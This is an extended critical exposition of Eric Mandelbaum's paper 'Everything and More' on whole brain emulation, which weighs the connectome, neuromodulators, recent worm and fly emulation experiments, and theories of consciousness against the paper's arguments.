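# Eric Mandelbaum's "Everything and More: The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation"

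## What whole brain emulation is and what Mandelbaum argues about it

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a computer model from the scan. When run, the model should behave much as the original brain would. People often call the process uploading, and the resulting mind, or supposed mind, an upload. Advocates have mainly hoped that WBE would lead to superintelligence, meaning intelligence that far exceeds human capacities in every domain, and to a kind of immortality for the person whose brain was scanned.

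Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, doubts that it will deliver either. He is known for work on belief and on the "language of thought", the hypothesis that people think in a language-like mental code. His *Everything and More* (The Journal of Philosophy, 2022, volume 119, number 8, pages 444–459) argues that copying a brain's wiring would probably not copy the mind. Its main target is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a technical report by the futurists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (the Roadmap). Baruch College's profile page, *Eric Mandelbaum*, lists an earlier Oxford fellowship that included the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the Roadmap.

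### Emulation, simulation and the connectome

Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word "emulation" from computing. An emulator for an old games console reproduces what the console's processor and memory did, step by step, so it can run the console's games. It leaves out the electronics, because the games depend only on what the processor and memory do with stored information. Sandberg and Bostrom say a simulation mimics the outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal processes that produce them.

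They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Take a system whose state at time t is x(t), which receives input I and produces output O(t) according to two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X(t) and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the inner dynamics match, not because someone chose a convenient G. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so even an excellent copy would drift away from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

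*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

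Sandberg and Bostrom say the model must include "all relevant properties" of the brain, and admit that deciding which properties are relevant is a crucial issue. Mandelbaum concentrates on the simplest candidate, the connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which. Like a wiring diagram for a house, it shows the connections but not what current flows at a given moment. Biologists published a connectome for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. Some projects use the word for a much coarser map of the links between brain regions, as does the Roadmap in its list of levels of detail.

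### What the idea assumes about minds

Functionalism is the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is, whatever it is made of. The view suits belief best. In their Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and wanted one. On a functionalist account, any state that perception can cause and that combines with desires to produce action in this way is a belief.

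If mental states are defined by their roles, then the same mental state can exist in different materials. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. A creature with silicon instead of neurons that believed there was beer in the fridge would prove that belief is multiply realizable. Every mental state an upload is supposed to have would also need to be multiply realizable.

Computationalism adds an account of how the roles are played, on which mental processes are computations over representations. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that rain makes the streets wet, can conclude that the streets are wet by a step that depends only on the form of the two beliefs, and a computer can carry out such steps. This draws on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can compute any computable function. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on a physical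 version of the thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system computes. They add that this would not make the computation practical.

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to see green or have a toothache. Mandelbaum thinks functionalism is much less plausible for phenomenal consciousness than for belief. A state that never responded to perception or influenced action could hardly count as a belief, but it is far from obvious that the look of green consists in a causal role.

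### Why emulation looked like the best route

Whole brain emulation was attractive because it would require so little understanding of the brain. The Roadmap lists among its assumptions "non-organicism", the thesis that one can emulate a brain by understanding its parts and their interactions, without a total understanding of the whole. On this view, engineers need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If rhythmic firing across the brain turns out to matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it is for. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the result as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". The Roadmap also concedes, however, that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to decide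 which data to collect and how to test the model.

Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that emulation had a second advantage: it had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of existing technology might reach, whereas artificial intelligence had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". Mandelbaum takes the metric for emulation to be the distance to a complete wiring diagram. The Roadmap's own measure is broader. It estimates the scanning, storage and computing power an emulation would need at each of several levels of detail, and compares these requirements with technological trends.

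Either way, the yardstick measures inputs. Whether the finished software would have a mind is a separate matter, and the Roadmap puts it at the top of a ladder of success criteria. The lower rungs run from a parts list of the brain up to an emulation whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other (criterion 5). Above them stand three more:

- **6a, social role.** The emulation can fill a human social role and be accepted in it, for example by doing every task in a normal job. In the limiting case, people who knew the original could not tell the two apart by their answers.
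- **6b, mind.** The emulation has subjective experiences of the same kind that the original brain would have produced.
- **6c, personal identity.** The emulation is a continuation of the original person, so that someone facing the procedure could rationally care about its future as their own.

Sandberg and Bostrom then decline to examine any of the three, citing the conceptual difficulties of consciousness. They say it is not obvious how the three relate to one another, or whether meeting criteria 4 and 5 would also satisfy them. They note that 6b assumes multiple realizability, while everything up to 6a seems to require no strong metaphysical assumptions. Leaving out these questions was reasonable for an engineering study, but Mandelbaum focuses on them, and immortality depends on 6c and, on most views, on 6b as well.

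He also takes a date from the optimists, and reports it slightly inaccurately. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios for when a project could afford enough computing power, when a scanner would work, and when neuroscience could turn scans into running models. He found a 50% chance of WBE before 2064 "if it ever arrives", with quartiles at 2053 and 2080. In 20% of the scenarios the hardware never becomes good enough. Mandelbaum reports the result as 50% confidence that WBE will arise by 2064, leaving out the condition that it arrives at all. Counting the failed scenarios would lower the figure to roughly 40%, and even that assumes neuroscientists can eventually learn to interpret the scans. Mandelbaum also credits the estimate to the success of connectomics, which plays only a small part in it. Sandberg cites connectomics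 projects in a footnote as signs that scanning research is getting under way, and draws the required level of detail from a range centred on the electrical behaviour of neurons.

Sandberg describes the inputs to his forecast as his own guesses and advises taking the results "with a great deal of salt". When he used a different set of historical data on computing costs, the share of scenarios in which hardware never suffices rose from 20% to 51%. Neuroscientists in a newer poll were more pessimistic about the date. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them. The median date by which they gave emulation a 50% chance was 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Respondents could also choose "never", so these dates do not carry Sandberg's condition. However, only about one in thirteen of the people who received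 the invitation replied, and probably few of them had much practice at forecasting.

The comparison with artificial intelligence has since reversed. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of experience in principle, with median estimates of 88% and 70%. But when asked which would come first, they gave machine learning a median of 50% and brain simulation 15%. They pointed to the money and effort going into machine learning and the poor record of large brain-simulation projects. The sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, but that bias doesn't obviously favour one type over the other.

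That survey concerned experience, and the evidence on capability is more direct. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), published by the evaluation organisation METR in November 2026, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled human would need. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the update, which adds much longer tasks, finds some capabilities still improving exponentially. Progress is less impressive on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI and found none of them useful. AI therefore now has an imperfect measure of progress, while Zanichelli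 and colleagues report that brain emulation still lacks standardised evaluation criteria and has made meaningful progress only in small organisms.

Events have therefore supported Mandelbaum's verdict more than his argument. The verdict, as his abstract states it, is that WBE is "at best, no more compelling" than other far-flung routes to superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop behind the Roadmap and wrote a book about a society of uploads, complains in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the paper never discusses the other routes and so leaves the comparison vague. Hanson is almost right. Mandelbaum mentions one alternative, building a complete model of the mind from a full understanding of its faculties, but only to explain why emulation looked more promising. He gives a reason to lower one's estimate of emulation taken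 alone.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, with the unstated premise at step 3 made explicit, the argument of *Everything and More* runs as follows.

1. Mandelbaum asks two questions. Would the connectome of a single mind suffice to produce a broad range of its psychological features, including personality, character, intelligence and felt experience? If so, would it also suffice for being the same person?
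2. For the sake of argument he grants physicalism, in the version on which every particular mental event is a physical event. He also grants that a Turing machine could compute whatever neurons do. Nothing in the paper depends on souls.
3. Anyone who answers yes to the first question must hold that causal roles make up the mind, that materials other than neurons can play those roles, and that the wiring settles which roles get played.
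4. The wiring does not settle them. A connectome omits the brain's chemistry, including neuromodulators such as serotonin and hormones such as testosterone, and this chemistry alters mood, motivation and behaviour.
5. Felt experience may not be a matter of causal roles in the first place. Some leading theories of consciousness would allow an upload to be conscious, but the biological theory, on which experience depends on the brain's specific machinery, would not. Mandelbaum does not claim that the biological theory is true, only that it is still a live option.
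6. The advocate must therefore choose. One option is what Mandelbaum calls subneural functionalism, on which the roles that matter belong to things smaller than neurons. There would then be far more to scan and to understand, and the shortcut that non-organicism promised would be gone. The other option is to accept the biological theory and doubt that uploads could be conscious at all.
7. Both of the promised benefits suffer. Uploads without felt motivation might do no useful thinking, which would block the route to superintelligence, and uploads without the original's temperament might not be the original, which would block the route to immortality.

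Mandelbaum says he has no knock-down argument against uploading, and he does not call it impossible. He also allows that uploading could provide some benefits without others. If the connectome were enough for propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop, uploads might be intelligent and useful even if nobody survived the procedure.

Mandelbaum does not distinguish between two kinds of copy, but the force of each step depends on which kind it is about. A *wiring-only upload* is software built from the connectome alone, and it may behave quite differently from the person it came from. A *functionally complete emulation* includes whatever detail it needs to behave as the original would, including chemistry. (Neither name comes from the literature.) Step 4 is an objection to wiring-only uploads. For functionally complete emulations, the same facts show only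 that the task is larger, perhaps hopelessly so. Mandelbaum thinks a molecule-for-molecule copy would be out of reach even in the medium to long term. Step 5 would apply even to an emulation that behaved perfectly.

Mandelbaum moves between the two kinds of copy. He starts from the idea that a connectome is, at first sight, all one would need, but he also quotes Sandberg's stated aim of "full functional equivalence", which describes the second kind. The Roadmap's goal is plainly the second kind too, and most participants in its workshop expected to need more than wiring. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of emulated minds, quotes a passage in which Sandberg himself says that the feasibility of WBE depends on functionalism, non-organicism and empirical facts that nobody can predict.

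### Minds that extend beyond the brain

Mandelbaum raises one further objection but sets it aside. According to the embodied mind thesis, moving around is itself part of thinking. The extended mind thesis goes further and counts some objects outside the body, such as a person's phone, as parts of that person's mind. If either is right, a copied brain running alone on a server would lack part of what it needs for a mind, just as a living brain in a vat would.

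Mandelbaum replies that these theories restrict the surroundings an upload would need, not the hardware that could run it. Software with something equivalent to senses and limbs, and some objects to deal with, would meet the demand. Providing these would be a small extra job for anyone who had already copied a whole brain. The Roadmap covers this in chapters on simulating a body and an environment, and assumes that accurate behaviour requires only the brain and some parts of the body. Work on small animals gives the reply some support. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations of *C. elegans* that connect a model nervous system to a model body in a model environment and reproduce basic behaviours, although they add that consistent embodiment is not yet standard practice in the field.

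This seems a sufficient answer to the extended mind thesis, since an upload could have access to the same phone. The body is harder to deal with than Mandelbaum allows. The chemicals that he later says a connectome leaves out include steroids from the adrenal glands and the sex organs, which lie outside the skull. A simulated body that supplied sights, sounds and working limbs but no hormones would omit some of the influences on mood and aggression that he appeals to at step 4. Zanichelli and colleagues include body-wide signals such as hormones among the things that an embodied emulation must encode. A functionally complete emulation would therefore need to model the body's chemistry as well as its movements, and how difficult that is depends on how finely the chemistry has to be modelled.

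## Whether a map of the brain's wiring is enough

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum's case against the connectome starts with the chemicals it leaves out, including serotonin, dopamine, norepinephrine, histamine and "countless neuropeptides" (small protein-like signalling molecules). These neuromodulators can change how a neuron behaves, not only how strongly it responds. He relies on a 2013 review by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who write that a modulator can turn a neuron that fires steadily into one that fires in bursts, and can switch a whole circuit on or off. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators can affect every neuron and synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another). Mandelbaum thinks it is reasonable to expect them to play an even larger role in human brains.

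Mandelbaum also notes that levels of testosterone, cortisol and serotonin help predict aggression, and that many antidepressants act on serotonin without changing the connections between neurons. Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, both prominent supporters of connectomics, pointed out in 2013 that drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. The same wiring can therefore accompany very different psychological states.

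That much seems right, but the drug example proves less than Mandelbaum needs. Someone who takes a sedative has a new mood but the same memories, skills and, mostly, character. So the wiring doesn't determine a person's state at a given moment, but it may still determine their lasting traits. Hormones are better evidence about lasting traits, because levels can differ between people for years. Even so, a correlation between testosterone and aggression doesn't show how much of someone's temperament would survive in software that gave everyone average hormone levels.

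An invented example shows the problem and the obvious fix. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 10, and three other neurons each send it an input of strength 4. The total is 12, so it fires. If a modulator then scales every input by 0.7, the total falls to 8.4 and the neuron doesn't fire. The connectome is the same in both cases, so software built from it alone would wrongly predict firing in the second. Adding one variable, m, fixes the model. The neuron now fires when m × (4 + 4 + 4) is at least 10, where m is 1 without the modulator and 0.7 with it.

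That repair required discovering m, measuring it, and learning what makes it rise and fall, but not simulating any molecules. A real brain has hundreds of modulators, which affect different cells differently and do more than scale inputs.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum concludes from this evidence that the advocate must accept either the biological theory of consciousness or subneural functionalism. If the advocate chooses subneural functionalism, the things that play mental roles might lie "perhaps far below" the neuron. Mandelbaum would find this very surprising, since he thinks most theorists favour the level of the connectome.

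Mandelbaum thinks that needing more than a map of the brain's wiring would ruin the appeal of emulation, since engineers would have more to scan and more to know. If the copy had to match the brain molecule for molecule, the computation itself might be intractable.

The evidence about modulators doesn't really force this choice. It concerns behaviour and mood, and gives no special support to the biological theory. Nor does it show that the neuron is the wrong unit. In the invented example, the neuron still plays its role, and the modulator is one more thing it responds to. Mandelbaum could fairly reply that the label hardly matters, because the model has to include m either way. That is true, but the question is then how far below the neuron the engineers must go, and there are many levels of detail between "some chemistry" and "every molecule".

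### How much detail the Roadmap called for

Sandberg and Bostrom divide that room into levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala proposed at their 2007 workshop.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and synapses whose state changes |
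| 5 | Ion channels, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in parts of cells |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes inside the cell |
| 10 | Behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a level from 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Modulation enters at level 5, in the middle of the consensus range, so many of the people Mandelbaum criticises already expected something close to the position he offers as a surprising fallback. Hanson makes much the same complaint in his reply.

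Sandberg and Bostrom's account of emulation covers more than the brain's wiring. They write that modelling all the interactions of modulators is "probably crucial", because modulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. In 2008 they counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, and they expected researchers to find about 50 more transmitters, based on the number of receptors with no known partner. They describe building quantitative models of all these interactions as a sizeable challenge. They also discuss hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells, called glia. Including glia could raise storage needs at least tenfold if their signalling turned out to matter in fine detail.

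Part of the confusion comes from the word "connectome". Sandberg and Bostrom put it at level 2, as a map of regions, and cite a 2005 paper by Olaf Sporns, Giulio Tononi and Rolf Kötter. Mandelbaum cites the same paper when he introduces the connectome as a map of the connections between individual neurons. He then points to the Human Connectome Project as a sign that such mapping is well under way. That project uses magnetic resonance imaging of living volunteers to chart pathways and shared activity between regions. Its resolution is a millimetre or two, and each cube of tissue that size contains thousands of neurons, so it can't produce a neuron-level wiring diagram. Mandelbaum therefore credits the optimists with progress they hadn't made. The relevant progress has come from electron microscopy of dead tissue, mostly from small animals.

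### Whether finer detail demands more understanding

Mandelbaum says that subneural functionalism "contravenes" non-organicism. Taken literally, this is a mistake. According to non-organicism, it is enough for engineers to understand the parts and how they interact, and those parts can be smaller than neurons.

Mandelbaum's practical claim that a finer model requires us to know more doesn't distinguish data from understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that finer levels need more data and far more computing power, but they think those levels need less understanding. To build a model at level 1, we must know what each area of the brain computes, which is likely to be extremely complicated. At the molecular levels, the data would be enormous but simple, mostly the types and positions of molecules, and the mechanics is already well known.

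This answers Mandelbaum in principle, but it helps least at the levels where emulation is most likely. At level 10, the physics is simple but the computation is infeasible. At levels 5 and 6, engineers would need to know what each modulator does to each type of cell, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call the biophysics of membranes complex.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gave a stronger version of the worry in a 2023 essay, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Neurons have many biochemical quirks. Someone who knows what a circuit is for can work out which quirks matter and replace the rest with something simpler. Without that knowledge, they have to reproduce every quirk correctly, and they have little to help them find the error when the finished model doesn't work. If Byrnes is right, non-organicism could be true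 of a perfect scan with perfect component models and still be a bad plan for producing them.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

*C. elegans* is the natural test of whether a wiring map is enough, because biologists have had its connectome for so long. Mandelbaum says we still have little idea what any of its connections do. This is too strong, since researchers have used the map to work out several circuits that link sensation to movement. But a large experiment published the year after his paper supports his main point.

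Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium activity (a proxy for firing) in the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 animals, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 6% of the measured pairs showed a reliable response.

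They then compared the responses with those of a computer model whose connection strengths came from the connectome and whose signs (whether each connection excites or inhibits) were guessed from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to respond more. Overall, however, the model's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. When the researchers let the strengths and signs vary to fit the data, without adding connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

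Some of the missing signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that largely lack this kind of release, and found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in normal worms but not in the mutants. One neuron, RID, has few and weak outgoing connections, yet activating it set off strong responses in cells that, judging by the wiring, should not have responded. Some of these chemical signals took effect in under a second, so they aren't just a slow background to synaptic signaling.

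Chemistry can't account for the whole mismatch, though. The mutants' responses fitted the wiring better than normal worms' did, but still poorly. The model's assumptions about timing and connection strength may also be wrong, and the worms were immobilised and carried genetic modifications that made them sluggish. Peptides may also matter less in a large brain, where they have further to drift.

Signals that travel outside the brain's wiring can also be mapped. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) combines anatomy, gene expression and tests of which peptides bind to which receptors into a draft map of the worm's neuropeptide signaling. A functionally complete emulation would need this sort of data in addition to the wiring.

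### What a walking fly proves

The most striking demonstrations have involved fruit flies. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself, and eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The simulation uses an existing brain model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, with connections taken from a fly connectome. The model exchanges information with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands down from the brain. The engineers use only a handful of these, much as a driver uses a steering wheel and pedals, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies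 move the legs. The visual input is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behaviour. Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The engineers say the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

Two weeks after the announcement, a team at the University of Washington showed that a convincing walk proves little about the wiring behind it. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues attached a model built from the worm's 302-neuron connectome to the body of a virtual fly. They kept the worm network fixed and trained artificial networks to translate between it and the body, rewarding them for imitating a real fly's movements. The resulting fly walked. Worms have no legs, so its ability to walk came from what the artificial networks had learned rather than from instructions in the worm's wiring.

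The team suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but didn't test this, and reviewers at the journal eLife asked for the comparison. One reviewer also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm network may have supplied a useful rhythm, and that walking may be an unusually easy case. The study is still a good reason not to conclude that a brain model is faithful because the behaviour is lifelike, whenever a trained component sits between the model and the behaviour.

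A new connectome led to a second wave of demonstrations in September 2026. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* gives the map's total as 166,700 neurons, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

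The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into how these projects worked and concludes, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said that the system had overlearned one track, made little use of what the fly saw, and failed on other tracks. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until it produced the right behaviour. Mineault also lists information the map lacks, even leaving serotonin aside: how much current a synapse passes, how long it takes, and the electrical properties of each neuron.

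### A fly brain with nothing trained

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) provides the comparison that the sphinx study lacked. The researchers built a network of 172,433 units from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. Inputs push each unit's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks away, and the unit fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. Every unit follows this same rule. The researchers took all the settings from an earlier model and trained nothing. They put the network in a virtual body and released it in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour, many of them behind walls.

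Across twenty runs in each arena, the flies reached 95% of the sources. The researchers also shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners. Flies with the shuffled wiring reached 18%. The particular pattern of connections clearly mattered, and this is the best evidence so far against the view that a connectome is useless without the chemistry.

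However, the network did less of the navigating than one might infer from the 95% figure. A hand-written rule calculated each turn by multiplying the difference in odour between left and right by one number from the network, which represented the balance between approach and avoidance. When the researchers fixed that number by hand in a simpler arena, flies with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 of 3 sources on average, up from 0.10. So the wiring determined whether the flies approached, but the rule did much of the steering. The model also used predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases, so it was a little more than a wiring diagram.

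Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven worked as they do in the animal, four failed, and four worked only with some qualification. One of these last four makes a startled fly jump. In a living fly, its final step depends partly on electrical junctions, which, as Mandelbaum had mentioned, the connectome doesn't record. In the model, the signal stopped at that step until the researchers added a connection by hand.

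The simulation of smell went wrong in a way that resembles the invented example. An odour activated 68% of the cells in a region that flies use for learning, against 5–10% in a real fly. Reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength lowered the median to 6.8%. When the researchers simulated dopamine's effect on learning, the simulated flies learned to avoid an odour even if it had been absent during training, but after this correction they avoided it only if it had been present.

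One number was enough, but the researchers knew that something needed fixing, and what a good fix would look like, because others had already measured how real flies respond to odours. This is a small example of Byrnes's point. No such measurements exist for most circuits in a human brain, and a fault that slightly changed someone's fears or attachments would be much harder to notice than one that left a fly unable to learn.

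### From flies to people

Wiring may explain less in mammals than in flies. Mineault points out that fly brains vary little from one fly to the next and that their wiring drives much of a fly's behavior, whereas learning plays a larger part in mammalian cortex. If so, an emulation of a person would depend more on the exact strengths of synapses, which are hard to determine from a wiring map.

Mapping the brain's wiring has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But mapping even a small mammal's brain could produce an exabyte of data (a billion gigabytes). Researchers can now record from about a million cortical neurons in mice, but datasets that include both wiring and activity from the same individual remain very rare in any species.

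Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, the question that divides Mandelbaum from the optimists. Candidates include neuromodulators, glia, electrical junctions and particular proteins. Most current models leave out neuromodulators, partly because they are harder to track across a whole brain than electrical activity. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, molecular data and activity from the same animals, in worms, larval zebrafish and flies, to find out which details a model can do without. They also see promise in expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve synapses, and which preserves molecular labels that electron microscopy mostly misses. Such a scan would record some of the chemistry along with the wiring, though researchers would still have to learn what the chemistry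 does.

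## Whether a computer copy of a brain could be conscious

Even an emulation that reproduces all of a brain's functions might feel nothing. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that whether it would be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and he compares three.

According to the higher-order thought theory, which the philosopher David Rosenthal defends, a person feels a pain only when they have a thought about that pain. According to the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars first proposed, a state is conscious when the rest of the mind can use it. For example, a driver who consciously sees a red light can brake, mention the light to a passenger, and work out whether there is time to check the map.

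Both theories define consciousness by its function, regardless of the material that performs it. In humans, the workspace may depend on competition between sensory and frontal areas of the brain, but Mandelbaum treats that as a detail about humans. If either theory is right, an upload could be conscious, but only if its software contained the monitoring thoughts or shared workspace that the theory requires. An upload that copied only the brain's wiring might contain neither if it misfired badly enough.

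The biological theory, which Mandelbaum takes from the philosopher Ned Block, instead holds that experience arises from the exchange between electrical and chemical signals, and that the brain's particular hardware is essential to it. Signals travel along a neuron as changes in voltage, and at most synapses a chemical carries them to the next cell. A program could calculate the results of this exchange without the exchange taking place. On this theory, such a program might have real beliefs but would have no experiences.

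Mandelbaum treats the biological theory as a serious possibility that hasn't been established, and calls it "extremely underspecified". How much the theory should worry advocates of uploading depends on the arguments for it, and Mandelbaum reports two from Block.

### The explanatory gap

Nobody can currently explain how seeing red could be the same thing as a pattern of firing neurons. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap, usually citing a 1983 paper by Joseph Levine. The gap is in our present understanding, so someone could still find the missing concepts. Block argues that functional theories can't explain why the gap exists. If being conscious just meant being available to the rest of the mind, it is hard to see why it would be so puzzling.

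Mandelbaum says in a footnote that he includes this argument only for completeness, and that he can't quite see how the gap helps the biological theory, which seems to face the same gap. He is right to doubt it, because it is no easier to see why a chemical crossing a synapse should feel like anything than why a broadcast signal should. In a January 2026 podcast interview, Block himself told the physicist Sean Carroll that solving the problem would take "some real breakthrough".

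### Sperling's letters

The other argument starts from an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Participants saw an array of letters, for example three rows of four, for a fraction of a second. When Sperling asked them to report as many letters as possible, they could name only three or four of the twelve. In other trials, a tone sounded after the letters had disappeared, and its pitch indicated which row to report. Participants could then name three or four letters from whichever row the tone indicated.

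Participants didn't know in advance which row they would need, so they must still have had information about at least three letters in every row when the tone sounded. That makes at least nine of the twelve letters, over twice as many as they could name without a cue. Block concludes that experience "overflows" access, meaning that people experience more than they can use in thought or report.

1. While the array was on the screen, participants consciously saw all twelve letters.
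2. If the global workspace theory is true, every conscious state is available for report.
3. Most of the letters were not available for report.
4. So the workspace theory is false, and similar reasoning counts against the higher-order thought theory.
5. The biological theory doesn't define consciousness by access, so it alone of the three can explain the result.

Step 3 is the easiest to attack. Participants could have reported almost any of the letters if the tone had picked out its row, so each letter was available even though the twelve together were not. Mandelbaum defines global broadcast as a readiness to be used. A workspace theorist who accepts that definition can say that all the letters were conscious and available, and that the bottleneck came later.

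This reply doesn't suit every version of the theory. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a neural version in which information becomes conscious through "ignition", when activity passes a threshold and spreads widely across the brain. The letters that participants didn't report presumably never triggered ignition. Someone who holds this version therefore has to reject step 1 and deny that participants consciously saw all twelve letters.

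Sperling's experiment shows that the visual system held information about most of the letters, but not that all of this information was conscious. Participants might have had a real experience of a screen full of letters without experiencing the shape of each one. Mandelbaum cites two sets of critics without explaining their objections. Ian Phillips (2016) has stressed in his work on Sperling that the cue comes after the letters have gone, so it could affect what people experience as well as what they remember. Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum (2017) start from the idea that perception is probabilistic and works in stages. If so, the visual system might hold only rough estimates of each letter, and the cue might help sharpen the estimates for one row. There would then be no complete set of sharply seen letters of which people could access only a part.

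None of this refutes Block. People do have the impression that they see the whole array, and Block accepts that impression as accurate. But even if he is right about overflow, step 5 supports the biological theory only because Mandelbaum has left out the alternatives. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience arises when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. This could happen without the person being able to report anything, so the theory explains overflow just as well. These feedback loops are part of the brain's wiring, and nothing in Sperling's results suggests that experience depends on anything smaller.

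It is unsettled whether an upload could be conscious under recurrent processing theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, groups it with theories that emphasise the brain's dynamics, and notes that these mostly leave open whether the same dynamics in another material would be enough. A good emulation would have the same pattern of feedback as the brain, so it could be conscious if that pattern is what matters.

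Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi originated and Mandelbaum also leaves out, gives much less support to the idea that an upload could be conscious. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, summarise its objection to digital consciousness as "Causal power determines consciousness". The relevant causal powers are those of the physical machine, whatever program it runs. An ordinary processor's circuits are connected very differently from neurons, even when it runs a model of a brain. Supporters of the theory therefore expect even a perfect emulation on such a machine to have almost no experience, although non-biological hardware with brain-like physical connections might have plenty.

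### Missing detail and the wrong material

Mandelbaum adds that the biological theory has support besides the overflow argument, and turns to the neuromodulators that a connectome leaves out. He treats two separate problems as one. If serotonin matters to experience only through its effects on neurons, a more detailed model could include those effects. But if experience requires real chemical signalling, more detail would not help, because simulating molecules does not produce real chemical signals.

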